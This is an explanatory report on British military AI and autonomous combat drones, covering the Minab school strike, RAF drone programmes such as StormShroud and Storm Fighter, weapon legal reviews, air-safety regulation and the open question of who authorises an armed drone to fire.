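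On 28 February 2026, a US missile strike hit a primary school in Minab, Iran, and killed at least 157 people, most of them children, according to Drone Wars UK. The school stood on land that had once belonged to a neighbouring military facility, but a wall had separated the two for at least nine years. American forces were using the Maven Smart System, which combines intelligence from many sources, generates targets and recommends weapons. Officials told Bloomberg News that staff had reassessed more than a thousand potential targets in days, work that had taken weeks or months in earlier conflicts. Some staff expected the software to detect out-of-date information.

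Accounts of the software's part in the attack differ. Cole and Wilkinson relay a report that an algorithm identified the target and human oversight failed to catch the error. Bloomberg's sources, as quoted by Drone Wars UK, put more emphasis on old intelligence and on people who relied too much on Maven. The Pentagon had not published its own investigation more than six months after announcing it. In both accounts, people remained responsible for approving targets, but this did not prevent the attack on the school. British forces might do better, but if they reviewed targets at the same speed, they would also be tempted to assume that the software had already checked them.

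RUSI judged that the Digital Targeting Web has strong foundations but gaps remain in putting it into practice. Its recommendations include addressing shortages of digital skills in the organisations that design, assure and operate the web. The RAISOs reported similar shortages a year earlier. RUSI also wants the ministry to test the network at a realistic scale and publish its reference architecture, the plan of how the parts fit together. Publishing the plan would mainly help companies build compatible equipment, but it might also let outsiders see where in the chain a person must give approval.

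### "Autonomous by default, human by exception"

On 13 November 2026 the Bureau of Investigative Journalism reported on slides, released under freedom of information law, that describe targeting as "autonomous by default, human by exception". The phrase alone does not specify which steps would run without a person or what would count as an exception. It could mean that software finds and tracks objects continuously while a person still authorises every attack, which would raise few new questions. It could also mean that a network sends a target to a weapon and lets the weapon fire unless something prompts a human review, which would raise harder questions.

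British policy does not obviously forbid this, since it accepts limits set beforehand as a form of human control. People could write the list of exceptions, such as any target within 500 metres of a home, any match below a certain confidence score, and any attack on a person. They could narrow the list for a war at sea and widen it for a city. In May 2024 the ethics panel heard a similar suggestion that suppliers should build in a "dial" for human involvement so users could set the right limits.

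There is also a good argument that reviewing fewer targets would improve human judgement. If the network proposes 1,000 targets in an hour and ten officers have to check them all, each target gets 36 seconds. If the software sends them only the 50 most doubtful, each gets 12 minutes, enough time to look at recent images or telephone somebody. The officers might well exercise more real control over those 50 than over the whole list. RUSI's *Modern Targeting in European Militaries*, published in August 2026, makes a related recommendation that armed forces change how they delegate authority so that operations can move quickly, while keeping robust legal and ethical safeguards.

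The objection is that software would decide which cases a person sees. If 20 of the 1,000 targets are mistakes and the software flags 12 of them, eight wrongful attacks go ahead even if officers catch all 12. If officers instead checked every target in a hurry and caught half the mistakes, ten would go ahead, so the exception system would do slightly better. But if the software flagged only six mistakes, at least 14 wrongful attacks would go ahead, and the hurried officers would do better. The case for the design therefore depends on what share of its mistakes the software flags, which the ministry would have to measure before relying on it.

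Such a filter is likely to miss some errors. If a database lists a school as a naval building, a rule that sends schools to a human reviewer will not flag it. The software may even give the target a high confidence score, because the building is exactly where the database puts it. People also cannot disagree with a machine about a target they never see, and members of the ethics panel wanted to strengthen their ability to disagree.

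The word "default" is also a problem because the ministry's own default since 2022 has been human-machine teams. If a network is autonomous unless somebody has listed an exception, people must foresee every situation in which they will be needed. That may be acceptable for a ship's defences against missiles, where the range of possible targets is small. For attacks on buildings and vehicles in a town, it is hard to see how such a network would give a commander the "meaningful human control" that Britain has promised, because the facts that decide whether an attack is proportionate can change from one street or hour to the next.

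Accountability gives the commander who switched on the network a strong reason to set careful limits but, as with the radar finder's patrol mode, it does not amount to control. The Ministry of Defence could reply that the commander remains accountable. Its 2025 report on the RAISOs explained context-appropriate human involvement in much this way, as people meeting their legal obligations in their particular roles.

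### Calls for testing and openness

In October 2026 Cole and Wilkinson called for guardrails such as mandatory testing and transparency about how the government puts its policies into practice. They argued that without them, rapid investment in military AI could undermine the security it is supposed to provide.

JSP 936 requires testing, but teams can tailor the requirement. A stricter rule could list tests that no project may drop, or require a body outside the project to carry them out. Following such a rule would take time and need specialists whom the RAISOs cannot find, so a government that wanted it would have to pay for more testers or accept delays to some projects.

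The need for tests may grow as Britain gains access to new data. In August 2026 Andy Burnham signed an agreement that lets Britain train military AI on Ukrainian battlefield data, as Cole and Wilkinson describe. Real images from a war could make software much better at recognising military vehicles, but they would not show how it performs in places with different weather, terrain or civilian traffic.

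Openness is more difficult, because some secrecy protects the weapons. An enemy who knew the conditions in which a drone's software fails, or the confidence score at which it holds fire, could exploit them. This justifies withholding technical details of a system, but not everything about how the ministry applies its rules. If the ministry published the number of weapon projects with a severe ethical risk rating, for instance, an enemy would learn very little, and Parliament would get some idea of how often senior officials examine such projects.

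The campaign group Drone Wars UK has tried to fill some of the gaps, and in 2026 it published a list of 26 military AI programmes. The ministry refused to give it any details of three RAF programmes on the list, Deep Thought, Omnia and Organon. The refusal is not evidence that they have broken the rules, as their purpose may be harmless or there may be good reasons for the secrecy, but it prevents outsiders from finding out whether the rules affect these programmes at all. In remarks published by Computer Weekly, the group also called the ministry's claims about AI weapons "vague to the point of meaninglessness". That goes too far as a description of JSP 936, which contains many specific duties, but it is more accurate about the evidence that anyone has carried them out.

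Some of the missing information may not be held in one place. A freedom of information request showed in November 2026 that the ministry does not centrally track the use of AI in writing policy documents and leaves individual staff to check the output (Thomas, 2026, *UK MoD does not centrally track AI use in policy documents*). This does not reveal a breach, because it concerns paperwork rather than weapons and JSP 936 exempts low-risk office tools. Weapon projects should be much better documented, because the directive requires evidence for decisions about ethical risk. Parliament could ask how many of those decisions have been made without requesting details of the weapons.

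## Which uncrewed combat aircraft is Britain acquiring?

The RAF has one autonomous collaborative platform (ACP) in service, StormShroud, a small drone that carries a radar jammer. Britain is also developing an armed jet, Storm Fighter, and plans to test a jet drone on its aircraft carriers. The funding figures below come from the UK Ministry of Defence's Defence Investment Plan and cover the four financial years to 2029–30.

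| Aircraft | Role | Funding in the plan | Stage reached in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| StormShroud | Jams radars to protect Typhoon and F-35B | No separate figure | In service since May 2025, according to the RAF |
| Storm Chrome | Electronic attack | No separate figure | Announced in July |
| Storm Fire | One-way attack | No separate figure | Announced in July |
| Storm Fighter | Fights beside Typhoon and F-35B, later Tempest | £300 million | BAE Systems has built a prototype |
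| Project Vanquish | Tests a jet drone on a carrier | Part of almost £240 million | Sea trial due by the end of 2027 |
| Drones for Tempest | Fight beside the new fighter | No separate figure | No design announced |

Most of the money still goes to crewed fighters. The ministry plans to spend, over the same four years, £5.4 billion on Typhoon and £8.6 billion on GCAP, the programme that will produce Tempest.

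### Aircraft that the RAF can afford to lose

In its 2024 strategy, the Royal Air Force sorts ACPs into three tiers, according to how much the loss of one would matter:

- Tier 1 drones are disposable and fly one mission or very few.
- Tier 2 drones are "attritable". The RAF expects them to survive a mission but accepts that some will not.
- Tier 3 drones are survivable. They are so valuable that losing one would significantly affect how the RAF fights.

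The RAF considers these losses tolerable partly because there is no crew on board to rescue. It also expects an ACP to cost about a tenth as much as a crewed aircraft, and it wants to spread a mission's tasks over several drones so that the others can continue if one is shot down.

If enemy air defences shot down one aircraft in ten on every mission, a pilot would have about a one in eight chance of completing 20 missions, and no air force could ask that of its crews for long. Losing £20 million drones at the same rate would cost an average of £2 million for each drone sent on a mission, which a commander might well accept to destroy an important radar.

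Because the RAF can accept losing a drone, it can send one into areas that are too dangerous for a Typhoon. These are often the areas where an enemy is most likely to jam the drone's radio link. If the link fails, people can control the drone only through the limits they set beforehand. But because a drone has no crew to protect, the RAF could also set it to hold fire whenever its software was uncertain, and accept that it might be shot down as a result. That would be much harder to ask of a pilot under attack. The strategy does not discuss this option for drones.

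Under the strategy, the RAF wanted to be operating disposable drones by the end of 2024, a target that StormShroud missed by about five months. It wanted attritable drones to be a "critical component" of the combat air force by 2030, and drones, including those designed to accompany the GCAP fighter, to work seamlessly with GCAP by 2035.

The RAF aims for the drones to work "without continuous human control", which it lists alongside automatic target recognition. This includes reorganising themselves when some are lost. If a group lost its only jammer, for instance, another drone might take over the jamming without waiting for an order.

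The RAF expects remote commanders and supervisors to each control a growing number of drones, and acknowledged in 2024 that autonomy was not yet good enough to remove people from the whole system. Its analysts had already listed likely uses for the drones, including "up-threat targeting & attack" (finding and striking targets close to enemy defences), jamming, acting as decoys and relaying communications.

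### StormShroud and its successors

StormShroud is much smaller and slower than the phrase "combat aircraft" suggests. According to the Royal Air Force's *StormShroud Takes Flight*, it has a wingspan of 3.5 metres, cruises at 46 knots (about 85 kilometres an hour) and can reach 12,000 feet. A crew launches it by catapult, and it lands using a parachute and an airbag. It carries a jammer called BriteStorm. FW MAG's *Project Vanquish* places it in Tier 1, the disposable category.

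At that speed it cannot keep up with a Typhoon. It would take more than two hours to cover 200 kilometres, so the RAF would have to launch it well before the fighters arrived, or from close to the radars.

Official accounts disagree about when StormShroud entered service. The RAF gives May 2025, but a government press release of June 2026, *UK drone transformation to strengthen Armed Forces*, promised to bring it into service "this year". The two dates may refer to different stages. 216 Squadron made the first in-service flight at the Spadeadam ranges in June 2025, then spent the rest of the year testing the drone and developing tactics. It flew several together on Salisbury Plain that December. StormShroud is therefore in service in that a squadron owns and flies it, but the RAF has not shown that it is ready for war.

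StormShroud is also less autonomous than its category implies. When an MP asked how it worked autonomously with other ACPs, Pollard (2025) replied in *Unmanned Air Systems* that it did not yet do so, because there were no others to work with. The RAF reported in 2026 that work on "advanced autonomy" had begun. StormShroud carries no missile or bomb, so nobody has to authorise weapons release, but somebody still has to decide what to jam and when.

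Air Chief Marshal Sir Harv Smyth, the head of the RAF, announced two more drones in July 2026. Storm Chrome will carry out electronic attack, and Storm Fire is a one-way attack drone that can hit targets up to 1,000 miles away, according to Breaking Defense (2026). Forces News' *RAF's autonomous fighter programme named Storm Fighter* adds that Storm Fire is for the RAF Regiment, which defends air bases.

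Storm Fire could raise the question of human control before Storm Fighter does, because it is a one-way attack drone. Human control would depend largely on how the drone finds its target. People would choose the target before launch if they gave it the coordinates of a building, much as they would for a cruise missile, but its software would choose if it searched an area for a type of vehicle. The RAF has not disclosed which method it intends to use, or whether anyone could call the drone off during a flight that might last for hours.

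### Storm Fighter

In 2022, Britain cancelled Project Mosquito, an earlier demonstrator for a combat drone to fly with its fighters, on the grounds that further investment no longer made "a huge amount of sense", according to Breaking Defense's *Drones, fighters, armored vehicles* (2026). That cancellation is a reason to treat the dates for Mosquito's successor with some caution.

The Defence Investment Plan provides £300 million to start a programme of autonomous jets. Pollard named the programme Storm Fighter on 16 July and called the aircraft a "guardian angel" and an "attack dog" for the crewed jets (*Minister for Defence Readiness and Industry Luke Pollard MP keynote speech*, 2026). The aircraft will accompany the Typhoon and F-35B first and Tempest later, according to Jennings's *Farnborough 2026* (2026).

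A week later Wes Streeting, two days into his job as Defence Secretary, gave more detail in *Defence Secretary Wes Streeting MP, keynote speech at AGF Defence Summit* (2026). He said the drones would act as "eyes and ears", carry missiles and confuse the enemy. They would fly "five at a time and 500 miles ahead of the Typhoon pilots controlling them", and would cost a fifth as much as a Typhoon.

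A Typhoon 500 miles behind the drones would need about an hour to reach them at a typical airliner's speed. Its pilot could not check a target by eye or with the Typhoon's own targeting camera, and would have to rely on the drones or other sources on the network for any information about a vehicle on the ground.

Brontanax, the prototype that BAE Systems unveiled on the day of Streeting's speech, is the best guide to what Storm Fighter might be. BAE has worked on the project since 2022, and has spent about £300 million of its own money so far, according to AIN's *BAE Systems Unveils Brontanax Collaborative Combat Aircraft* (2026). The aircraft is roughly the size of a Hawk training jet and weighs more than five tonnes at take-off. It has two internal weapons bays, which can also hold a decoy.

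BAE intends Brontanax for electronic warfare, precision strike and air-to-air combat. Company officials told TWZ that the aircraft's bays can take every weapon the RAF now uses (*Brontanax Fighter Drone Is The UK’s Big Leap Into Collaborative Combat Aircraft*, 2026). That would include air-to-air and air-to-ground missiles, which raise rather different problems in identifying targets.

The price makes it harder to place Brontanax in a tier. BAE is aiming for 70% to 80% of a fighter's capabilities at less than 25% of the cost, or around $25 million each (Young, 2026, *UK’s BAE enters uncrewed fighter competition with ‘Brontanax’*). That is at least twice the share of a fighter's cost that the RAF assumed in its strategy when it argued that losses would be tolerable. BAE has not commented on how readily the RAF could accept losing one. Brontanax probably belongs at the expensive end of Tier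 2, and the RAF may be more reluctant to risk it than the word "attritable" suggests.

### Who would control Storm Fighter's weapons?

Ministers and BAE have said who would operate the drone but not who would authorise it to fire. Streeting referred to Typhoon pilots "controlling" the drones. BAE says the operator could be a Typhoon pilot or a mission commander on the ground. TWZ notes that BAE gave no details of the autonomy system or how much the aircraft could do without human control. Pollard did not mention the subject either in his speech naming the programme.

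"Controlling" could mean approving every shot, which is closer to what the RAF calls conditional autonomy. It could also mean assigning the drones an area and a type of target and letting them choose within those limits, which is closer to what the RAF calls high autonomy.

The answer may also differ between missions. BAE has described an experimental scenario in which drones carry Meteor, a long-range air-to-air missile, to extend the reach of Typhoons defending an area. The drone might only need to carry and launch the missile, after the Typhoon pilot finds an enemy aircraft on radar, identifies it, selects it and orders the launch. A drone hunting mobile radars far beyond the Typhoon would have to do more of the finding and identifying itself, and perhaps the selecting as well.

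BAE and the defence company QinetiQ tested the control of drones from a Typhoon under Project Hera, which they announced in September 2025. Janes reported that the tests were entirely simulated and that real-world trials were expected in 2026. The tests covered the data links, the pilot's controls and displays, and "goal-based autonomy", which normally means that a person gives the software an objective and the software works out the steps. Neither company has specified whether the goals included attacking a target, or whether a drone would need a person's approval before firing.

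### When will it fly?

Published dates for Storm Fighter run from 2027 to the early 2030s, mostly because they refer to different events.

The Defence Investment Plan of 30 June 2026 set a goal of flying a concept demonstrator "by at least 2030", with service to follow as soon as possible. Britain might therefore not fly its first demonstrator until 2030, the 2024 strategy's deadline for making attritable drones critical to the force.

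Three weeks later, Streeting adopted Brontanax as the government's demonstrator and said it would fly in 2027. The ministry could move the flight ahead of the plan's 2030 deadline because BAE had already built the aircraft. BAE planned to power it up by the end of September 2026, begin ground trials in the first half of 2027 and fly it in the second half.

BAE also plans to fly Brontanax with a crewed Typhoon fighter by the end of 2027, according to The Aviationist's *BAE Systems Unveils Brontanax, UK's First Collaborative Combat Aircraft* (2026). AIN reports that this will happen during Steadfast Defender, a NATO exercise. That leaves six months at most between Brontanax's first flight and the joint flight, so even a modest delay in the ground trials could push the joint flight into 2028.

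Streeting aims to have Storm Fighter operational by the end of the decade, and BAE says that Brontanax could be in service by 2030. Jennings, in another report from the show, gives two dates for an operational capability, the turn of the decade and the early 2030s. A few aircraft in one squadron might be enough to meet the earlier date, and a useful fleet might follow some years later.

The budget also suggests a small fleet. At $25 million (roughly £19 million) each, £300 million would buy about 16 aircraft, enough for three of the groups of five that Streeting described. Even that assumes the UK Ministry of Defence spends none of the money on development, which is its intended purpose. A larger fleet would need funding from elsewhere, or from the years after 2030, when the ministry hopes to provide an autonomous capability for every combat air squadron.

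Brontanax is also still a candidate. In July BAE's chief executive hoped for a British order, and other companies, some foreign, were expected to compete. The RAF helped to develop Brontanax, which gives BAE an advantage, but if another company wins, the software and the division of work between pilot and drone could be different.

### The Navy's drone, and the Army's

The Royal Navy wants drones to fly with the F-35B from its two large carriers. Under Project Vanquish, it is looking for a jet that can take off from these ships without a catapult and land on them without arresting gear, the cables that stop an aircraft on deck. Find Tender's notice, *RFI INDUSTRY*, specifies a Tier 2 aircraft with high subsonic speed and a "credible payload and endurance".

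Vanquish is a test, using a demonstrator valued at £12 million according to Shephard's *Royal Navy launches Project Vanquish to test carrier-launched drone*. The almost £240 million in the Defence Investment Plan covers early Vanquish trials and Project PANTHEON, the wider effort to mix crewed and uncrewed aircraft on the carriers. The notice gave a nominal target of the end of 2026 but allowed for a later date. By May 2026 the Navy was planning joint flight trials with the RAF by the end of 2027, according to Naval News' *Royal Navy progresses towards Project Vanquish demo from aircraft carrier* (2026).

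The notice requires the aircraft to "operate autonomously" from the carrier. In this trial, that probably refers to taking off, flying and landing. FW MAG lists strike among the later roles, along with surveillance and refuelling other aircraft. The Navy has not published anything about who would authorise an attack, and it does not need to settle that to test take-off and landing.

Storm Fighter and the Navy's drone could turn out to be the same aircraft, since the ministry wants its combat drones eventually to fly from both land bases and carriers. AIN reports that Brontanax can take off from a carrier without a catapult, but would need a stronger undercarriage and some form of arresting system to land on one. It would then not meet the Vanquish requirement to land without an arresting system.

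The Army has the firmest published plan for armed drones of this type. Under Project NYX, it will spend £220 million on drones to accompany its Apache attack helicopters. In a June press release, the government promised up to 24 of them, operational by 2030, for reconnaissance, precision strikes and electronic warfare. It called them "autonomous" but did not explain whether the Apache's crew would approve each strike. A decision on this for NYX might set a precedent for the RAF, although a helicopter crew would probably be much closer to its drones than a Typhoon pilot 500 miles away.

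### The drones intended for Tempest

Britain, Italy and Japan aim to field the crewed fighter from 2035, according to FlightGlobal. Britain spent £2.7 billion on GCAP between 2024 and the publication of the investment plan, which adds £8.6 billion over four years. In July 2026 the partners awarded a £4.6 billion contract for design and testing to Edgewing, the consortium that leads the work.

In May 2026, *RAF could be forced to wait until 2040* (Starkey, 2026) reported that late funding might delay Tempest until the late 2030s or beyond. The investment plan has since supplied the money, which removes the main cause given for the delay, but the time already lost cannot be recovered. BAE is also building a crewed demonstrator to test some of the fighter's technology. FlightGlobal had reported that its first flight was expected before mid-2027, but the target is now late 2027. Brontanax is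 due to fly at about the same time, so reports of a British "demonstrator" taking off that year could refer to either aircraft.

GCAP, the three-nation fighter programme, will include combat drones to fly with the fighter, according to The Aviationist, and BAE calls Brontanax a "stepping stone towards GCAP". The ministry also intends its own combat drone programme to use technology that the GCAP partners are developing. The partners have not named a design for the GCAP drones or said publicly how autonomous they will be or who will authorise them to fire. The British plan gives no separate budget for the drones.

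If the timetables hold, RAF crews will have flown with Storm Fighter for about five years before they receive the first Tempest. The way Typhoon pilots work with their drones would then be the obvious starting point for Tempest. Tempest's cockpit designers will have to make many of their choices well before 2035.

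## What must be approved before an armed drone may fly and fire?

An armed drone needs two approvals beyond those required by JSP 936, the ministry's AI policy. Military lawyers must determine whether the weapon is lawful, and the people responsible for air safety must accept the risk of flying it. Neither approval authorises a particular attack.

### The legal review

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires a state to determine whether international law would prohibit a new weapon, means or method of warfare "in some or all circumstances". The duty applies while the state is studying, developing, acquiring or adopting the weapon, so it begins well before the weapon enters service. The treaty does not prescribe a procedure.

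The Ministry of Defence's *UK Weapon Reviews* (2016) describes how Britain reviews new weapons. Three serving military lawyers, one each from the Navy, Army and RAF, carry out the reviews. In 2016 they belonged to the Development, Concepts and Doctrine Centre (DCDC), a think tank inside the ministry but outside the three services' chains of command. An RAF commander who wanted a new drone therefore could not order them to approve it, although they worked for the ministry that was buying it.

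The ministry has since reorganised DCDC twice, and the centre now operates as Defence Futures and Force Design, according to Defence Futures. The ministry's guidance page, *UK weapon reviews*, still names DCDC, so it is unclear whether the lawyers moved with it.

The lawyers review a weapon when the ministry commits money to developing a capability, when it commits to buying a particular weapon, and when the finished version enters service. One lawyer follows the project between reviews. Postings normally last three years, so a project such as Storm Fighter could easily still be running after two of its reviewers have moved on.

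Lawyers examine the results of tests and trials, including live firings and computer modelling, and cite the evidence they relied on in footnotes. The procurement team checks that the draft advice describes the technology correctly. A second lawyer must also sign the advice, which guards against legal mistakes, but both lawyers depend on evidence from the project and could easily overlook a danger that the trials missed.

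The Ministry of Defence applies the legal review to data links, target acquisition equipment and software that processes target data, as well as to missiles. Much of the Digital Targeting Web should therefore need review, even where its software only advises people. New uses of old equipment may need one too. For example, moving a missile from a Typhoon to a drone might need a review because its target might be chosen differently.

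The lawyers reviewing a weapon can clear it, clear it with limitations, or find it unlawful. They can also record a "non-review" if they decide that the equipment does not need a review. Limitations are probably the most useful result for an autonomous weapon. For the invented radar finder, the lawyers might accept approval mode anywhere but restrict patrol mode to places without civilian traffic.

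A weapon that passes the review can still be used unlawfully. The review also tests the weapon against the law, not British policy, so a drone could pass and still lack the context-appropriate human involvement that policy requires.

The public seldom learns the result of a weapon review, because reviews contain classified details of how weapons perform. The ministry has been more open about its procedure. In autumn 2015 DCDC held what it called the first international forum on weapon reviews, where 14 states compared their methods and academics joined some sessions. The published account does not include the number of weapons British lawyers have restricted or rejected.

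### Software that changes after the review

A review covers a weapon as it is at the time, but its software may change every few weeks. The Lords committee asked for reviews suited to weapons that learn, and asked the government to set thresholds that would trigger a new review.

The Ministry of Defence replied in 2024 that a new review "would be appropriate" if an update caused "material changes" to the nature of a weapon or capability. It did not define "material". In its 2016 account, the ministry had set a lower threshold, promising a further review after "any change" in a system's use or capability. The later wording leaves more to officials' judgement, though they may regard the two as equivalent.

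A hypothetical new radio for an armed drone shows why it can be hard to decide whether an update needs legal review. The 2016 account gives a new tactical radio as an example of equipment that may not need review, but it lists data links among the things that do. A radio that reports only the drone's position and fuel would probably need only a recorded decision not to review it. A radio that carries pictures of the target to the pilot, and the pilot's command to fire back to the drone, is a data link. Suppose the new one resists jamming better but sends a still picture every five seconds instead of live video. The missile and targeting software are unchanged, but the pilot might miss a bus turning into the street. The lawyers are supposed to consider whether new equipment affects the performance of the whole platform, and this radio clearly does.

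The second update is a retrained target classifier, the part of the software that identifies vehicle types. If the team trains it to recognise a fourth type, the drone can attack a new kind of target, and either wording should trigger a review. It is less clear whether a review is needed if the team only adds more pictures of the original three types.

Suppose the old version wrongly marked ten out of 10,000 civilian vehicles as radars, and the new one marks six. The new version is better overall, but if the 10,000 vehicles include 200 mobile cranes, and mistakes about cranes have risen from one to five, the error rate for cranes has gone from 0.5% to 2.5%. That would matter to a lawyer who had cleared the drone for use near a port. The 2016 wording would probably require a new review, provided that "capability" includes accuracy. Under the 2024 wording, the project team could argue that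 the nature of the weapon had not changed.

The lawyers could reduce the problem by writing a threshold into each review. They could record the target types, the conditions and the highest error rate they had accepted for each kind of civilian vehicle, and ask to see any update that went beyond those limits. Routine updates could then go ahead without overloading a small legal office. The ministry has not published any such threshold.

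Software that keeps learning in service is harder still to approve. If each drone adjusted its classifier after every flight, the drones would soon be running software that the lawyers had not reviewed, and two drones from the same batch might behave differently. The Ministry of Defence admitted that such systems pose particular challenges and that its reviews would have to adapt. A simple solution is to stop the software from learning in service and treat each retrained version as an update.

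### Permission to fly

The Military Aviation Authority (MAA), which regulates air safety in the armed forces, places every British military drone in a category before it flies. The categories in the MAA's *RA 1600*, which it rewrote in November 2025, reflect the danger to people on the ground and to other aircraft, but not the danger to whoever the drone attacks.

| Category | Main limits | Main safety requirements |
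|---|---|---|
| Open | Under 25 kg, normally within the pilot's sight, no higher than 120 metres | A basic safety checklist and checks on the software |
| Specific S1 | Under 25 kg, up to two kilometres from the pilot | A basic safety checklist and checks on the software |
| Specific S2 | Any weight or distance | Duty holders, a full safety case, and a release to service or permit to fly, unless the MAA agrees exceptions |
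| Certified | Any weight or distance, where the risk would otherwise be too great | The S2 requirements plus certification of the aircraft |

The safety case is the argument, with evidence, that the aircraft is safe for a particular use. The release to service is the document that permits regular flying within stated limits.

A drone as heavy as Brontanax would fall into S2 or the Certified category. The Military Aviation Authority (MAA) would choose based on its size, where it would fly and whether it could avoid other aircraft. Certified drones follow almost the same rules as crewed aircraft because they pose a similar risk to life, according to the MAA's *RA 1606*. Following those rules could be expensive for an aircraft that the RAF wants to be cheap enough to lose.

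A drone in any category may carry weapons, but those below Certified need a special clearance from the Military Aviation Authority (MAA). The rules for S2 drones are slightly confusing, because the MAA requires this clearance to arm them but does not list it among their required paperwork. For an S2 or Certified drone, the team must describe any proposed weapon and how the drone would deploy it, and identify where the drone would fly when armed. The team must also explain how it will get approval for the ordnance, which has its own safety regulator.

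A Military Aviation Authority (MAA) panel normally replies within 60 working days, and the drone may not fly until the MAA has issued a letter confirming its category. The operator must apply again before going beyond the letter's conditions, for example by using different equipment or flying in a different environment. These written conditions are a clearer trigger than "material changes", because an engineer can compare an update with them. In June 2026 the MAA relaxed the system for the smallest drones, replacing the letter with an operator identification scheme for the Open and S1 categories, according to *MAA regulatory instructions (RI)*.

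### Autonomy and machine learning in the air

The MAA allows autonomous operations in every category if procedures cover whatever the pilot is not directly controlling. It defines these as operations in which the remote pilot cannot intervene, leaving aside emergency procedures. The hypothetical drone that patrolled a coast and chose which radar to attack would not meet this definition, because an operator could recall it by radio. The definition suits a regulator concerned with collisions and crashes, but permission to operate autonomously in this sense does not settle whether software may choose a target.

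The regulator, the Military Aviation Authority, gave its most detailed public advice on machine learning in *Use of Artificial Intelligence within Systems and Equipment* (October 2025). The notice concerns AI that affects an aircraft's flight path, engines or safety features. It might apply to target-recognition software if the drone turned towards whatever the software detected, but probably not if the software only marked vehicles on a screen.

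The regulator, the Military Aviation Authority, expects AI to meet the same standard of assurance as any other system. It recommends that early machine-learning models stay fixed after training and operate only within a defined design domain. Systems that adapt in flight would bring "significant certification challenges" until engineers better understand how to assure them. The regulator also warns that nobody can test an AI system in every foreseeable condition, so developers should expect some abnormal behaviour and design the aircraft to cope with it.

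One approach is to have a conventional program enforce a few strict limits. For example, a neural network might choose a drone's path beside a Typhoon, while a simpler program rejected any turn that would bring the two aircraft within 150 metres of each other. For drones without certification, the regulator also suggests manual overrides and "kill" switches. Jamming would disable a switch that depends on a radio link, but not the simpler program on board.

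This advice is not binding. Such notices "do not constitute Regulatory requirements", according to the Military Aviation Authority's *MAA regulatory notices (RN)*. In May 2026 the Military Aviation Authority (2026) said it intended to write broader guidance on AI and autonomy, which it expected to be advisory too. The notice still has more influence than its legal status suggests, because a project that ignored it would have to persuade the regulator that its aircraft was safe.

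### The people who accept the risk

Every S2 or Certified drone that the RAF operates needs aviation duty holders, who are personally and legally accountable for risk to life. The Military Aviation Authority's *RA 1020* sets out three levels of duty holder. The head of each service is its senior duty holder and appoints operating duty holders, two-star officers (air vice-marshals in the RAF) who own the safety case for each aircraft. Delivery duty holders, usually the commanders of air stations, sit below them.

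Duty holders must keep the risk tolerable and as low as reasonably practicable. If they cannot show that it is, they must stop routine flying. Their ordinary superiors may not direct or try to influence these decisions. Budget-holders can overrule a duty holder's objection to a spending plan but cannot make the duty holder accept the resulting risk. Duty holders can therefore keep an aircraft on the ground, a power that the Responsible AI Senior Officers lack.

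Duty holders are responsible for safe flying, but not for risks from enemy action. A duty holder could ground a drone because its software might fly it into a village. The operational commander decides whether its missile may strike a vehicle in that village, and must obey the law of armed conflict and the rules of engagement. The ministry's 2022 AI principles seem to go further, since under them duty holders are not to accept a system that they cannot adequately control. RA 1020 contains no matching duty for weapons.

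On operations, a commander may order an aircraft to fly outside the limits in its safety case. If there is time, the commander must first consult the duty holder, who can extend the limits and own the added risk. If the duty holder declines, the commander can go ahead but must accept the risk and record the reasons. A duty holder who strongly disagrees can take the matter to the Chief of the Defence Staff. In an emergency, the commander can act first and justify it afterwards, though the Military Aviation Authority considers 72 hours the longest reasonable period for flying outside the limits this way, except in the most exceptional cases.

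Suppose a drone's safety case allows it to fly only in daylight, and a commander urgently needs it at night. The commander may accept a greater chance that it will crash. But if the targeting software has been tested only in daylight, it is also more likely to mistake a lorry for a radar in the dark. The commander's power to accept flying risks does not cover the risk of such a mistake, which international humanitarian law (IHL) governs.

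### What could the RAF relax in a war?

In its 2024 strategy for collaborative drones, the Royal Air Force expects that high-risk operations may require it to "modify, adjust, or dispense with" some of the normal regulatory process for acquiring equipment. It limits this term to activity that faces a threat, so the passage does not justify skipping parts of the process for ordinary peacetime flying. The strategy does not list the processes concerned, but the rules themselves show how much the RAF could change or drop.

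| Process | Could the RAF relax it? |
|---|---|
| Aviation safety rules | Yes, with the MAA's agreement, or on operations if a commander accepts the risk |
| Steps in JSP 936 | Yes, by tailoring them and managing the extra risk |
| Timing and form of the legal review | Yes. In urgent cases lawyers can give their advice orally and write it up later |
| The duty to determine whether a new weapon is lawful | No |
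| Distinction, proportionality and the rest of IHL | No |

There are good reasons to relax some safety rules. A rule that protects people in Lincolnshire from a falling drone may serve little purpose over the Norwegian Sea, and delay in a war can also lead to deaths. The Military Aviation Authority can already lawfully grant exceptions to particular rules under *RA 1605*, if the team behind an S2 drone supports its request with a safety argument and evidence. Where Parliament has exempted a military activity from civil law, the ministry's rules must still make the activity at least as safe as that law would have done, so far as is reasonably practicable.

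One set of weapons trials may serve several purposes, so shortening it can weaken more than one approval. A month of test flights might show the duty holder that a drone flies safely and show the lawyers how often its software picks the wrong vehicle. If the RAF cut the month to a week, a commander could accept the higher risk of a crash, but the lawyers would still have to decide whether the weapon was lawful using about a quarter of the evidence. They could impose tighter limits, such as requiring a pilot to approve every target.

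The Royal Air Force says that some drones' level of certification may also mean that all training with them takes place in simulators. Pilots might then fly beside the real drones for the first time in combat, and discover only there how the drones' behaviour differs from the simulation.

Ministers want to simplify the rules in peacetime as well. In December 2025 the Ministry of Defence acknowledged that regulation was a major barrier to uncrewed systems, according to the UK Defence Journal's *Britain to buy thousands of drones and vows faster rollout*. Two months later it asked companies and others for evidence in its *Review of the regulatory system governing uncrewed and autonomous systems in defence* (2026). The review covers safety and operational rules from development to deployment, and the ministry wants them to be "as permissive and simple as possible". Most of its six questions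 concern cost, delay and obstacles. None asks directly whether a rule is too weak, though respondents could raise the point.

The review was still under way on 8 July 2026, when Pollard answered a question from the shadow defence secretary, James Cartlidge. The ministry also expects a bill then before Parliament to help by creating regulatory "sandboxes", according to the UK Defence Journal's *UK reviewing rules that slow drone testing, MPs told*. A sandbox normally lets developers test a product under relaxed rules and close supervision. Such tests could give lawyers and duty holders more evidence about a drone before it enters service, if they cover its targeting as well as its flying.

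## Who would decide when a drone fires?

Neither the government nor the RAF has said publicly who would give an armed British drone permission to fire. Under the policy of context-appropriate human involvement, that person could be a pilot who approves every shot or a commander who sets limits before take-off. Who decides will probably vary with the mission.

### What officials and BAE have said

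The published policy of the Ministry of Defence (MOD) binds its staff until ministers replace it. Remarks in speeches and interviews are not binding, and the people making them changed repeatedly in 2026. Drone Wars UK's *UK Military Drone and AI Programmes* (2026) reports that John Healey resigned as Defence Secretary that summer, that his successor, Dan Jarvis, was soon replaced by Wes Streeting, and that Andy Burnham replaced Keir Starmer as prime minister.

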